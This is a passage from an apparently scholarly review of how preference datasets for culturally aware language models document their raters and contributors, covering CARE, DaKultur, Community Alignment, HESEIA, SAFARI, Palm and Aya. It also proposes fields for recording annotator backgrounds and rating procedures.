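| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

Random tie-breaking may explain much of this instead. Each answer had about three raters, who chose between five ratings, so all three could easily give different ones. The team broke such ties at random, which would explain why the majority vote was barely better than picking one rater. Averaging also leaves one label per answer, but it did nearly as well as keeping all the ratings. Under either explanation, a paper that describes its raters in detail but not how it combined their ratings may omit the more influential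 fact.

### When the answers are too alike

Ali and colleagues deliberately collected a wide range of answers. Preference datasets more often contain answers that one or more language models generated without any special effort to vary them, and these answers may be very similar.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mostly at Meta, compared the variety in people's preferences with the variety in models' answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with national samples representative in age, gender, education and region. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 everyday requests, such as for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother, and chose between four answers to each.

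For most requests, the answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of values. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Of the four answers, two represented the ends of the dimension, one took a balanced position, and one was a Llama model's default answer. The team scored each person's choices from 0 (traditional or survival) to 1 (secular-rational or self-expression), excluding choices of the default answer.

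In all five countries, people's scores were spread widely around the balanced position. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers fell in the corner that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. In Hindi, some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values.

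Some of the spread in the human scores may be noise. Each person saw about 14 requests on these two dimensions together, and people choosing at random would also get scores scattered around the middle. The models' scores are steadier because they average over all the relevant requests. This difference weakens the comparison somewhat, but it doesn't explain why the models leaned so consistently one way.

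People from different countries had similar scores, which is a problem for anyone who wants to tune a model to a national culture. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores were similar because the requests were everyday and non-political, whereas the survey behind the two dimensions covers God, abortion and national pride. For a request for travel tips, "French preferences" may mostly be an average of French people who want quite different things.

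They then tested whether a model can learn a preference from answers that are all alike. The requests came from PRISM, and GPT-4o acted as the rater, picking the answer that best fitted one of the four values. The candidate answers came from one Llama model, from the 21 models in PRISM or from a Llama model told to write four responses that "represent diverse values". Zhang and colleagues call this last method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. With ordinary sampling, a set of four answers included a traditional one 15% of the time on average and a survival one 30% of the time. The instruction raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

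The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised training and DPO. The win rate is how often GPT-4o rated the tuned model's answer closer to the intended value than the untuned model's, so 50% means tuning brought no improvement.

| Value that the rater favoured | Ordinary answers, one model | Ordinary answers, 21 models | Deliberately varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
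| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The clean design uses two artificial raters, one who always prefers tradition and one who always prefers the opposite, so they differ as much as two raters can on that dimension. Their judgments of ordinary answers from one model barely changed Llama, but their judgments of varied answers moved it in opposite directions. Across all the methods, values and model sizes tested, varied answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. The exception involved showing the smaller model examples in its prompt, without training it.

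GPT-4o, rather than a person, supplied the judgments and also graded the results. That does little harm here, because the study tested whether the tuned model would learn its rater's preferences, whatever they were. The evidence that varied answers help is weaker for values other than these four, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

If a team finds that the raters' identity made no difference, the answers may have been too similar for raters to disagree about. Suppose that in all four replies to the Iranian taxi driver, the passenger accepts the free ride. Raters from Tehran can then only choose the most gracious acceptance. The paper could truthfully report native Persian raters, but the model would not have learned taarof from them.

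A paper should therefore report the origin of both the candidate answers and the raters. For the answers, it should name the models that wrote them and give the language, the instructions and the number of answers per request. It should also report whether raters could reject all the answers or write a better one. It should report the instruction to represent "diverse values" too, because that instruction leaves a language model to decide which values to include.

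Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The annotators earned between 28 and 90 dollars an hour, depending on country and education, and were told to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so other researchers can compare how different groups judged the same answers.

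The team is also unusually open about whom it failed to reach. The instructions were in English and every annotator needed some English, so the preferences may not represent places where nobody speaks it. Men made up 69% of the Indian annotators, and half of the French annotators had at least some graduate education. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The team selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match targets for age, gender and ethnicity. It could not balance education, and it warns against treating the subset as fully representative. These details let users of the data see that "Indian preferences" would be a misleading label for the full Indian sample.

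### How much does a rater's background explain?

There is also evidence that a rater's background reveals very little about that person's judgments. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten sets of ratings on matters such as toxicity, politeness and irony. After allowing for differences between the texts, they found that the raters' recorded characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings, depending on the set. By comparison, characteristics and attitudes explained 72% of the variation in presidential votes in a survey of American voters.

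The 0.5% comes from a task that looks thoroughly cultural, in which volunteers from 87 countries judged whether behaviour was socially acceptable. But the volunteers gave only basic information about themselves. The analysis also assumed that each characteristic has a separate, additive effect, so it would miss, for example, an effect of age found only among women.

Language models also gain little from such information. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, asked models to predict individual people's ratings of toxicity and sentiment, with and without a description of the person. For two of the larger models, the description raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. The study prompted models without tuning them, so it measures how much a description helps predict a person's ratings and doesn't show how much tuning on those ratings would change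 a model.

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, seem to disagree, since they found significant differences between groups. For their dataset, POPQUORN, they recruited samples matched to the US population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. For the same comment, Black participants' ratings were about 0.29 points higher than White participants', and people aged 60 to 64 rated it 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ significantly. Pei and Jurgens warn that a system trained on White people's ratings may underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black and Asian people. Their regression accounts for differences between comments but not between individual raters, each of whom rated 50 comments, so it probably overstates the statistical certainty of these differences.

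The two findings are compatible. POPQUORN is one of the datasets that Hu and Collier analysed, and background explained 2.9% of the variation in the same offensiveness ratings.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that 100 people from Tehran and 100 from a village choose between two replies to the taxi driver. In reply A the passenger insists on paying three times, and in reply B only once. Sixty of the people from Tehran prefer A, as do 40 of the villagers. Count a preference for A as 1 and for B as 0. The overall average is 0.5, and the group averages lie 0.1 above and below it. The share of the variance that group membership explains is

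$$R^2=\frac{0.1^2}{0.5\times 0.5}=\frac{0.01}{0.25}=0.04$$

This 4% is close to the typical figure in Hu and Collier. Someone who guesses a person's choice from where that person lives will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The effect on the model can be much larger than one would expect from the 4% figure. If the researchers take a majority vote within each group, A is marked as better in the Tehran dataset and B is marked as better in the village dataset, so the two models are trained on opposite labels for this pair.

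If the researchers keep all the verdicts, the result depends on the setting $\beta$. Training that fits the data perfectly makes $\sigma$ in the DPO formula equal to the share of people who prefer A, which is 0.6 for Tehran and 0.4 for the village. With $\beta$ at 1, tuning on the Tehran verdicts multiplies the probability of A relative to B by 1.5, and tuning on the village verdicts multiplies the probability of B relative to A by the same factor. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Because the choice of $\beta$ can turn a modest difference between groups into a large difference between models, there is good reason to report it.

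A paper should report who was in its annotator pool because average judgments differ between groups. A model trained on judgments only from Tehran would have learned something that most of the villagers reject. If the pool includes several groups, the paper should also report how often their majorities disagreed.

Because group membership only weakly predicts an individual's preferences, a few members can't safely represent the group. If researchers pick five people at random from Tehran in this example, there is a 32% chance that most of them prefer B, the villagers' choice. With 51 people, the chance falls to about 7%. A paper therefore needs to report the number of raters per item and how much they disagreed, since "rated by native speakers" could describe either five people or 51.

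It is also a mistake to infer an individual's opinion from a group average. Statisticians call this the ecological fallacy, and Hu and Collier cite a 2023 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues that raises it about annotators. Having one rater from the village doesn't mean a team has included "the village view", because 40% of villagers hold the other view. It would be safer to publish each person's verdicts under a pseudonymous ID, as Kirk and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did, so that others can compare individuals and try different groupings.

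Age and gender may be the wrong things to record for many cultural tasks. Hu and Collier suggest that some of the unexplained variation comes from personality, moral beliefs and lived experience, which datasets rarely cover. For taarof, where raters grew up and how often they take part in such exchanges would probably be more informative than their age or gender.

Their low percentages are also weak evidence about how much raters from inside and outside a culture differ. In seven of the ten datasets, all or most of the raters lived in North America, and none of the tasks depended on a custom that only some of them had grown up with. Whether someone was raised in Iran might predict judgments about taarof far better than race or age predicts judgments about Reddit comments. A team could check a claim that its Iranian raters were essential fairly cheaply, by giving the same pairs to people who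 have never lived with the custom and counting how many judgments differ.

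## What should be reported about preferences collected from native speakers?

Guo and colleagues built CARE to test whether preferences from native speakers improve a language model's answers about their culture. The final version, presented at EMNLP in November 2025, has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and 31,700 answers with human ratings, about nine per question. The tuned models improved. The paper describes its annotators in more detail than just "native speakers", but it is still hard to work out whose preferences the models learned.

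### From ratings to training pairs

Some of the questions and reference answers in CARE come from earlier work, and annotators wrote the others. They rated each answer from 1 to 10. The team then paired each question's highest-rated answer with its lowest-rated one and trained the models to prefer the first.

Language models often explain "laowai", a Chinese word for foreigners, as disrespectful, but Guo and colleagues describe it as typically neutral. Suppose an annotator gives a 9 to an answer that calls the word neutral, a 2 to one that calls it an insult, and scores in between to seven others. The training pair includes only the first two answers and shows which scored higher but not by how much, so it looks the same as a pair whose answers scored 9 and 8.

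Choosing the highest- and lowest-rated answers makes sense, because a second annotator is unlikely to reverse a 9 and a 2. But when one person rates all nine answers, the top rating partly reflects that person's taste as well as the answer's quality. A paper can show how much this matters by reporting the typical gap between the two ratings and how often a second annotator would reverse their order.

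An overall agreement figure is a poor substitute for this. If each question yields one pair, the 3,490 pairs use at most 6,980 of the 31,700 ratings, so agreement across all the ratings would mostly reflect ratings of answers the models never trained on.

The "laowai" case also shows that a matter of fact can depend on the rater. A student in Beijing may use the word without meaning offense, but a foreigner who has heard it shouted across a street might find it offensive. Other Chinese speakers could agree with either of them.

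### What the gains show

Tuning on CARE improved cultural performance by an average of up to 29%. Guo and colleagues also found that CARE's modest amount of native data worked better than larger sets of generic preference data.

Models that started out weak on cultural questions gained little from preference tuning, while stronger ones gained more. This makes sense if the tuning mainly changes which of its possible answers a model is likely to give. A model with almost no information about Arab wedding customs can be trained to give one good answer about them, but it has no related information for the training to bring out. A community with little text online might therefore benefit less from a preference dataset than one whose culture the model already partly covers.

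The team tuned models from 2024, and newer models contain far more knowledge. Given the pattern just described, newer models might benefit more from native preferences, but they also have less left to learn. The 29% figure therefore can't be used to predict the result for a model released in 2026.

CARE also includes questions about foreign countries. Training on native and foreign examples together worked better than training on either kind alone. This is hard to explain if the gains come only from annotators' inside knowledge of their own culture, because a Chinese annotator has no inside knowledge of Germany. The foreign examples may teach a more general habit, such as giving a specific local answer instead of a vague one. If the combined set was also larger, its size could explain part of the improvement.

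Each item in a dataset of native speakers' preferences needs two labels, one for the culture the question is about and one for the culture of the person who rated the answers.

### Native annotators or better questions?

CARE differs from generic preference data in both its annotators and its questions, so comparing the two doesn't by itself show that native annotators are worth paying for. Generic datasets contain many requests for things like summaries and programming help. A model trained on 3,000 questions about customs and food could easily get better at such questions regardless of who rated the answers.

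Two more datasets would help separate these explanations. One would apply the isolating design to CARE, keeping its questions and answers but taking the ratings from people outside the culture. The other would have CARE's annotators rate answers to general requests. Suppose generic data raises a model's score by 2 points and CARE raises it by 8. If outsiders' ratings of CARE's answers raise the score by 7, the native annotators account for only 1 point of CARE's 6-point advantage, but if outsiders' ratings raise it by 3, the native annotators account for 5.

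An outsider with a search engine can spot a wrong date for a festival but would do much worse at judging whether a condolence message sounds cold. How much native speakers' judgments differ from outsiders' therefore probably depends on how many questions of each kind a dataset contains, so a paper should report those numbers too.

Guo and colleagues published CARE's 450 test rows on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, separately from about 28,100 rows of main data. This separation prevents a model from memorising the test, but it does not make the test independent of the annotators, who supplied some of CARE's questions and reference answers.

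A paper should report who wrote the test questions, who wrote the reference answers, and whether any of these people also rated training data. An annotator who likes long answers with some historical background may rate such answers highly in the training data and write reference answers in the same style. The tuned model will then move closer to the references, and its score can rise even if it has learned nothing new about the culture. A gain on a test made by different members of the culture is much better evidence that the model has learned about the culture.

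The row counts also show why a dataset needs a version number. The public files date from June 2025, and their main data has about 3,600 fewer rows than the number of rated answers in the November paper. The missing rows may be answers to test questions, or the team may have added them later. Anyone who tunes a model on the public files should report which version they used, because the paper's description of the annotators may apply to a somewhat different set of answers.

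### Who were CARE's annotators?

The first annotator pool had two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers. Even if each answer was rated only once, these nine people gave an average of about 3,500 ratings each. Another four Chinese, one Arab and four Japanese annotators took part in a check on 75 questions per culture.

The Chinese and Arabic annotators were university students. Guo and colleagues paid them $18 an hour and told them the data would be used to improve the cultural awareness of language models. The Japanese annotators were working people with university degrees and experience abroad.

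The ethics statement describes the students as "fluent in the respective languages", which is weaker than "native". It also compares their pay with the US federal minimum wage, so they may have been living in the United States. If they were, they could have been away from the customs they were judging for a few months or for ten years. The Japanese annotators' experience abroad probably helps them notice what foreigners get wrong, but it may also have changed their sense of what is normal.

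The team states that it collected no personal data from the annotators, so it can't have recorded each person's age, home region or dialect. This is a serious gap for the Arab annotators, because two people can't have grown up in more than a few of the Arab countries, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

The team also excluded contested topics, and describes CARE as complementary to datasets that explore diverse values and subjective viewpoints. This makes the small pool of speakers easier to defend, since two well-informed people may be enough to establish what guests bring to a wedding. It also narrows "preference" to which answers a few educated speakers found accurate and appropriate on fairly settled matters, so a model tuned on CARE has not learned what Chinese, Arab or Japanese people prefer where they disagree among themselves.

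### What high agreement shows

Annotators in the check agreed closely, with coefficients between 0.84 and 0.92. This is good evidence that they applied the scale consistently, rather than rating by mood or by their own reading of the instructions.

High agreement does not show that the annotators represent a population. Two students from the same southern Chinese city would agree perfectly that tofu pudding is sweet, and a northerner would disagree with both. A shared bias can even raise the agreement score. To see how, write the rating that person $i$ gives to answer $j$ as

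$$r_{ij}=q_j+s_j+e_{ij}$$

Here $q_j$ is the average rating that the whole population would give the answer. The term $s_j$ is the amount by which the rater's own circle, such as students at one university, departs from that average. The term $e_{ij}$ covers the individual's quirks and mistakes. If the three terms vary independently, the correlation between two raters from the same circle is

$$\rho_{\text{same}}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(s)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

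The circle's bias appears in the numerator, so it counts as agreement. With invented variances of 3 for $q$, 1 for $s$ and 0.5 for $e$, two raters from the same circle correlate at 4/4.5, or 0.89, which is well within CARE's range. If their circle had no bias, they would correlate at 3/3.5, or 0.86. If one came from a different circle with an equally strong but unrelated bias, the correlation would fall to 3/4.5, or 0.67.

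The agreement scores of 0.84 to 0.92 don't show which of these situations applies to CARE, because that depends on how different the extra annotators were from the first ones. A team learns much more from the same 75 questions if it recruits its second group from another region or generation than if it asks the first group's classmates. A paper should therefore describe the people in the agreement check as fully as it describes the main pool.

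Agreement also depends on the answers being compared. If one answer to a question is in the wrong language and another is excellent, almost anyone will rank them the same way. A team arguing that native speakers were necessary could report a second coefficient for agreement between native speakers and outsiders on the same answers. A coefficient of 0.90 among native speakers is stronger evidence for that argument if their agreement with outsiders is 0.50 than if it is 0.88.

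### A Danish study with more people and fewer ratings

For *DaKultur*, Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot (2025) opened a website where people could write requests about Danish culture and receive answers from three language models. Participants accepted or rejected each answer and could add a comment. The study collected 1,038 rated answers from 63 participants, or about 16 per person.

DaKultur's participants had more say over the content than most raters do because they chose what to ask. One asked whether herring can go on French bread, and another what to do with a 25-year-old who is single. They avoided politically and morally charged subjects even though the study was anonymous. CARE also contains mostly uncontroversial material, but there the researchers made that choice. A reader can learn this difference only from the documentation.

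The researchers still shaped the requests. In trials, people tended to chat with the models over several turns, which the models handled badly, so the team reworded the instructions until participants asked for one thing at a time. Five other Danish speakers then checked whether each request depended on Danish culture, and 94.49% passed. The paper describes the participants' backgrounds but gives less detail about these five, who could remove a request.

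The background form asked participants for the region where they grew up, their age by decade and their gender. All three questions were optional, but 94% of participants answered, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues could compare their participants with the Danish population. The Capital Region was 7% above its expected share, and Southern Denmark and Mid and Northern Jutland were between 4% and 12% below theirs. No participant was under 20 or over 70. An anonymous study can therefore record where its raters come from, although privacy is harder to protect when there are only nine raters.

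The form had no question about education, even though the team advertised the study mainly at universities and other higher education institutions. Education was therefore the most likely difference between the participants and other Danes, and nobody can measure how large it was. The form also had no question about native language. The title and abstract describe the participants as native speakers, but the published form would not distinguish a native speaker from a fluent immigrant who answered "other" for region.

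Müller-Eberstein and colleagues openly discuss recruitment in their limitations section and write that the study probably misses part of the Danish cultural landscape. Papers that cite a study tend not to repeat such warnings. *DaKultur*'s abstract calls the participants "demographically diverse", and *SDUs DAISY* (2026), a later benchmark of Danish culture, describes them in the same words. Other papers would be more likely to repeat a short provenance statement if it were in the abstract.

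### What the Danish ratings can support

The three models all started from Llama 2, an older open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They differed in their further training.

| Model | Further training | Danish proverbs | Danish citizenship test | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | Translated instructions | 49.1 | 58.5 | 13.9% |
| Llama 2 chat | Translated instructions | 57.3 | 55.6 | 15.0% |
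| SnakModel | Native Danish text, then translated instructions | 71.1 | 71.9 | 42.4% |

The first and last rows allow a fairly clean comparison because SnakModel is the base model with further training on ordinary Danish text. That training roughly tripled the acceptance rate. The abstract attributes this to "training on native-speaker data", which readers could mistake for training on the participants' ratings. The study used those ratings only to evaluate the models. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that others could use them for small-scale tuning, but until someone does, *DaKultur* provides no evidence that native preference data improve a model.

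This fits the earlier suspicion that preferences are a poor substitute for knowledge. Participants rejected answers because the facts were wrong or incomplete, and almost never because the Danish was bad. Training on more Danish text is an obvious way for a model to learn facts.

Because the form recorded participants' backgrounds, the team could also compare groups. Participants under 30 and those from the Capital Region accepted slightly more answers than others did, and the team adds that the models seem to suit young men from the capital slightly better. This is a reason for caution about tuning a model on such ratings, but the comparison is rough. Women asked more about food, lifestyle, education and norms, and men more about politics, trivia and geography, so the difference between men and women may come from the questions. With 63 participants, the team also had to merge each set of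 categories into two groups, such as the capital and all other regions, so Aarhus, Denmark's second city, was grouped with the smallest villages of Jutland.

Another drawback of the design is that each participant judged answers to their own requests, so the study can't show whether a second Dane would have agreed. In an example from the interface, someone asks for the easiest way to get around Copenhagen, one model suggests having a bike, and the comment on this answer is "not possible for everyone". A person who cycles to work every day might well have accepted it. DaKultur does include background information, which CARE has hardly any of, but it lacks an agreement check like CARE's. A good preference dataset needs both, and adding the missing part would have taken little work in either case. Guo and colleagues could have asked nine people where they grew up, and the Danish team could have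 shown some of the answers to a second participant.

### What "native speaker" leaves open

*Who Annotates in NLP?* found that most papers on social topics don't state whether their annotators are native speakers. The term "native speaker" can also mean many things in the papers that do use it.

Researchers ask native speakers both to supply knowledge, such as what a Danish proverb means, and to represent their community, so that their preference for one answer counts as the community's. One well-informed person can often supply the knowledge, but even a hundred native speakers may not represent the community if they are all professors. CARE and DaKultur mostly rely on native speakers for knowledge, and their documentation would need to be much stronger to support claims about what a community prefers.

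A report should give annotators' dialect and country, because a native speaker of a language may not know the culture in question. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), a test of how well language models handle Arabic dialects, has an unusually good table of annotators. It gives each person's native dialect, residence, age group, gender, degree, tasks and professional background. All were native speakers of Arabic, yet the table lists all three people who worked on the Saudi material as native speakers of Syrian Arabic, and a Palestinian who lives in the Emirates worked on the Emirati material. According to the paper, annotators who worked on a dialect other than their own had lived in the relevant country for 13 to 24 years. That may be enough for judging dialect, but it is less clear whether it is enough for judging how a Saudi family would like a guest to behave. The table lets readers raise this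 question, which would have been hidden if the paper had described the annotators only as native Arabic speakers.

In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), the Spanish recordings were labelled by one speaker each of Cuban, European and Rioplatense Spanish, the variety spoken around Buenos Aires and Montevideo. This is a good spread for three people, but they were all located in France, the United Kingdom or the United States, not in Spain or Latin America. Insults change quickly, and someone who left Havana in 2010 might miss a recent one, so the number of years since an annotator left their home country would be more useful to report than their current country alone.

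Many people grew up with more than one language, and the age at which they started learning a language describes their contact with it more precisely than whether they are native speakers. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) studied how people differ in judging whether a statement follows from another statement or from a picture. Its annotators worked in English. Most were not native speakers, but they had started learning it at an average age of 7.7. The team also recorded mixed upbringings, such as English with Asante Twi, a language of Ghana. A comparable measure for a culture would be the ages between which the person lived in it.

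All 12 annotators of *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023) described themselves as middle class. Nine worked in research related to language technology, and none was over 30. Few papers report class, but this one shows that annotators covering eight languages can still come from a narrow group. Its data statement also says that the people whose speech and writing the team collected were all native speakers, although it acknowledges that the original sources contain no demographic information about them.

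Some teams accept near-native speakers. *CulturALL* (2026), a multilingual test of cultural competence, used 15 volunteers who were either native speakers or had spent more than five consecutive years living and studying in the language community. Its table of volunteers shows that Chinese nationals covered Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese. The volunteer for Japanese had studied the language for ten years but lived in Japan for only one, which appears not to meet the stated rule. Publishing the individual entries was right because readers can now treat the Japanese results with more caution than the Vietnamese ones.

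Small annotator pools remain common in 2026. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of adapting models to varieties of English, recruited two native annotators for each variety. All were men except one woman for British English. The paper notes that the team paid any annotators who were not authors, which suggests that some may have been authors. Each annotator made 100 judgments, mostly by choosing which of two answers "sounds more dialectal". The instructions explain this as closer to how a speaker of the variety might naturally respond, but an answer can sound more dialectal without being more natural. An answer full of "g'day" and "mate" sounds very Australian, though few Australians would write it in reply to a question about tax. A team that tuned a model on such judgments would need to report the exact question annotators were asked, because the model could learn a caricature even from genuine native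 speakers.

Recruiting a more varied group of annotators does not help if their differences are lost when their labels are combined. *DialectLLM* (2026), a project that generates conversations in different kinds of English, used a professional firm to help recruit annotators with mixed backgrounds, to account for differences within a country. Three native speakers or linguists covered Nigerian English, and each label was decided by majority vote. If one of them knows a usage from the north of Nigeria that the other two have never heard, the other two outvote that annotator. Readers could see this only if the team published the individual votes.

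### Fields for a preference dataset

Most of the information missing in these cases was easy to collect at the time but is almost impossible to reconstruct later. A team can record it in ten fields.

| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Who wrote them, which culture each one concerns, and which topics the team or the participants avoided | Guo and colleagues excluded contested topics |
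| Answers | Which models or people wrote them, in which language, and how many there were per request | Müller-Eberstein and colleagues showed answers from three named models |
| Raters | Number of people per group, ratings per person, and how the team found them | 63 people, mainly through higher education |
| Background | Where each person grew up, dialect, current residence, years away, education and occupation | *DialectalArabicMMLU* lists dialect, residence and degree for each annotator |
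| Meaning of "native" | Self-description, test or other evidence, and the threshold for near-native speakers | *CulturALL* states a threshold and lists each volunteer |
| Question to raters | Exact wording, who wrote it, and whether it asks for accuracy, personal preference or what is typical | *DiaLLM* prints its instructions |
| Pairs | Rating scale, rule for combining raters and making pairs, typical gap, and how often a second rater reverses the order | Highest against lowest rating in CARE |
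| Agreement | Statistic, number of items, background of the additional raters, and individual ratings where possible | 75 questions per culture in CARE |
| Test | Who wrote and judged it, and whether any of them also rated training data | 450 separate rows in CARE |
| Terms and version | Pay, stated purpose, any right to withdraw, and the version of the files | A session code with which Danish participants can have their answers removed |

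Small pools need this record most, because one person's absence or preference can change so much. The number of raters that would be enough is a separate calculation, which depends on the population that the paper names. The entry itself can be short. For an invented set of taarof preferences, it might read:

> Two authors from Tehran wrote 500 requests about hospitality in Iran and the instructions for raters. Two named models wrote four answers to each request. Twelve raters, recruited through a university in Tehran and a newspaper in Tabriz, each judged the answers to 125 requests, so three raters covered every request. Eleven raters grew up in Iran and one in Germany; four speak Azerbaijani at home. Raters chose the answer they would most like to receive and could reject all four. All three raters agreed on 62% of requests. Nobody over 60 took part, and the team did not record income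 or religion. Five other people wrote the test.

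## What should be reported about datasets designed with a community?

People who rate answers usually have no say over which questions a dataset contains. Community projects often give them more influence, but papers use words such as "participatory" and "community-driven" for very different arrangements. People can supply examples, check examples others have supplied, or decide what the dataset is about and what counts as a good entry, and only the last of these is co-design.

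*EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) presents bias tests for Spanish and Catalan. Its "participatory approach" consisted of revising and translating an American test and adding templates inspired by a public survey about stereotypes in Spain. Survey respondents may have supplied ideas, but this description doesn't show that they had any say over the test. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* describes community partnerships and a single workflow for supplying new stereotypes and checking existing ones. That is a substantial contribution, but readers would still need to know who chose the subject and the categories.

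Masakhane, a research network for machine translation of African languages founded in 2019, is an early model for more ambitious projects. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes participation as a scale. It runs from crowd-sourcing, where people only help to collect data, up to projects where they also help to define the problem and to analyse and interpret the results.

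Masakhane aimed for the highest level of community participation. It had no entry requirements or fixed roles, and members voted on meeting agendas. Someone who joined hoping to translate school materials could learn to train a model and then guide the collection of the texts it needed. Within about a year the network had more than 400 participants and had produced benchmarks for over 30 languages. It worked this way partly because researchers from outside a society often can't find translators or check whether a translation is valid. *Masakhane* (2020) lists its authors in random order, after a symbol for the whole community.

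### What the contributors decided

Bagheri Nezhad cites HESEIA and SAFARI as evidence that co-design changes which stereotypes and harms a benchmark represents. The two projects gave their contributors quite different powers.

The HESEIA dataset came from a free, officially accredited course on bias in AI for secondary-school teachers, held in Córdoba, Argentina, in 2024. Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues (2025) report in *HESEIA* that 370 teachers enrolled voluntarily and 245 completed the course. The teachers worked with university tutors to design lessons for their own subjects, from physics to sex education, and the lessons reached 5,370 students. Teachers and students together produced 45,416 sentences in Spanish. Many form minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one social attribute, such as "A teacher from Buenos Aires is rich" and "A teacher from Buenos Aires is poor".

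Teachers helped design HESEIA's lessons and much of its content, but had considerably less say in its categories. They adapted the consent form for their students, and they and the students chose which variations of a sentence made sense in their school, whereas some earlier datasets filled in templates automatically. The researchers chose the minimal-pair format and took the list of bias types from an earlier English-language dataset, adding only the option "Other". Teachers used "Other" for 36.4% of the annotations in sociology, 32.4% in psychology and 28.1% in biology and natural sciences. One such entry is about the fans of Racing, a football club. Ivetta and colleagues left the analysis of these entries for later work, so nobody yet knows which categories the teachers would have added.

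Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) recruited 410 people for SAFARI in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with quotas based on the major ethnic groups. They worked with two organisations that operate in those countries, Mantaray and RAIN Africa. In a paid phone interview of up to 15 minutes, each person answered the question "What stereotypes do you know in your society and community?" and rated how offensive and how common each stereotype was.

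The interviewees supplied and rated examples but did not design the study. The local partner organisations had more power, since they helped decide who should take part and how to word the survey, and one person from each is a co-author. Verma and colleagues call their method "community-engaged", which fits better than "co-design".

Interviewees still had some control, because the open question let them name whichever groups they liked. The interview rules limited each person to three stereotypes about any one group and five about any one kind of identity, such as ethnicity. These limits make the collection more varied but also affect its proportions. A Kenyan who knew ten ethnic stereotypes and one about nurses could contribute the one about nurses but only five of the ethnic ones. The dataset may understate how much ethnicity dominates, so a reader who compares the categories needs to know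 about the limit.

Both of those datasets consist of stereotypes. Palm and Aya contain instructions and answers, which are suitable for tuning a model directly.

*Palm* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025) describes a year-long, "community-driven" project that produced 17,411 instruction pairs, written by people and covering all 22 Arab countries. The community consists of 44 researchers, all of whom co-wrote the paper. Four senior members, in consultation with a wider group, wrote the first guidelines, which included the topics and types of instruction. The other members used these guidelines for a pilot, and after a series of meetings the document grew to 100 pages. So the contributors could shape the rules as well as follow them, but the main text doesn't identify what they changed.

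That gap matters because the guidelines influence what a model can learn about Arab culture. They recommend using sources such as Wikipedia, books and government websites, and leaving out personal opinions on politics and religion. The section on religion covers historical sites, figures and institutions but avoids specific rituals. There are good reasons for this caution, but a model tuned on Palm might learn more about the history of a mosque than about how a visitor should behave during prayers, and a reader can't tell whether the annotators wanted that emphasis.

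Aya gave its contributors a great deal of freedom over content but less over the tasks. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes volunteers who wrote new requests and answers, edited existing ones and rated each other's work. The organisers set these three tasks and started from the 101 languages supported by an existing model, mT5, but volunteers could decide what to write about. The project's Telugu ambassador, for example, told a newspaper that the team had included as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as it could find. Volunteers also contributed so much in Wolof, which was not on the original list, that the organisers added it to the dataset.

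Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced a quality score. One of the guidelines that came with it encouraged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and answers then became much longer. A model tuned on these answers may be wordy in dozens of languages partly because the organisers preferred long answers.

| Dataset | Supplied examples | Checked examples | Decisions by contributors | Decisions by organisers |
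|---|---|---|---|---|
| HESEIA | Teachers and students | Teachers, with friends and relatives for some material | Lesson plans, consent wording, variations of sentences | Sentence format, list of bias types |
| SAFARI | 410 interviewees | Interviewees rated their own examples | Which groups to name | Sampling and survey wording (with local partners), limits per group |
| Palm | 44 researchers | Other members of the team | Revisions to the guidelines | First list of topics and types of instruction |
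| Aya | Volunteers | Other volunteers | Content of new examples | Three tasks, scoring, original list of languages |

### Harms that earlier datasets lacked

SAFARI provides good evidence that asking different people brings up different harms. An earlier collection, SeeGULL Multilingual, covered Swahili in Kenya, but SAFARI's Swahili portion shares only four identity terms with it and adds 168. StereoSet, another earlier collection, includes seven African nationalities, but all its stereotypes about them came from people in the United States.

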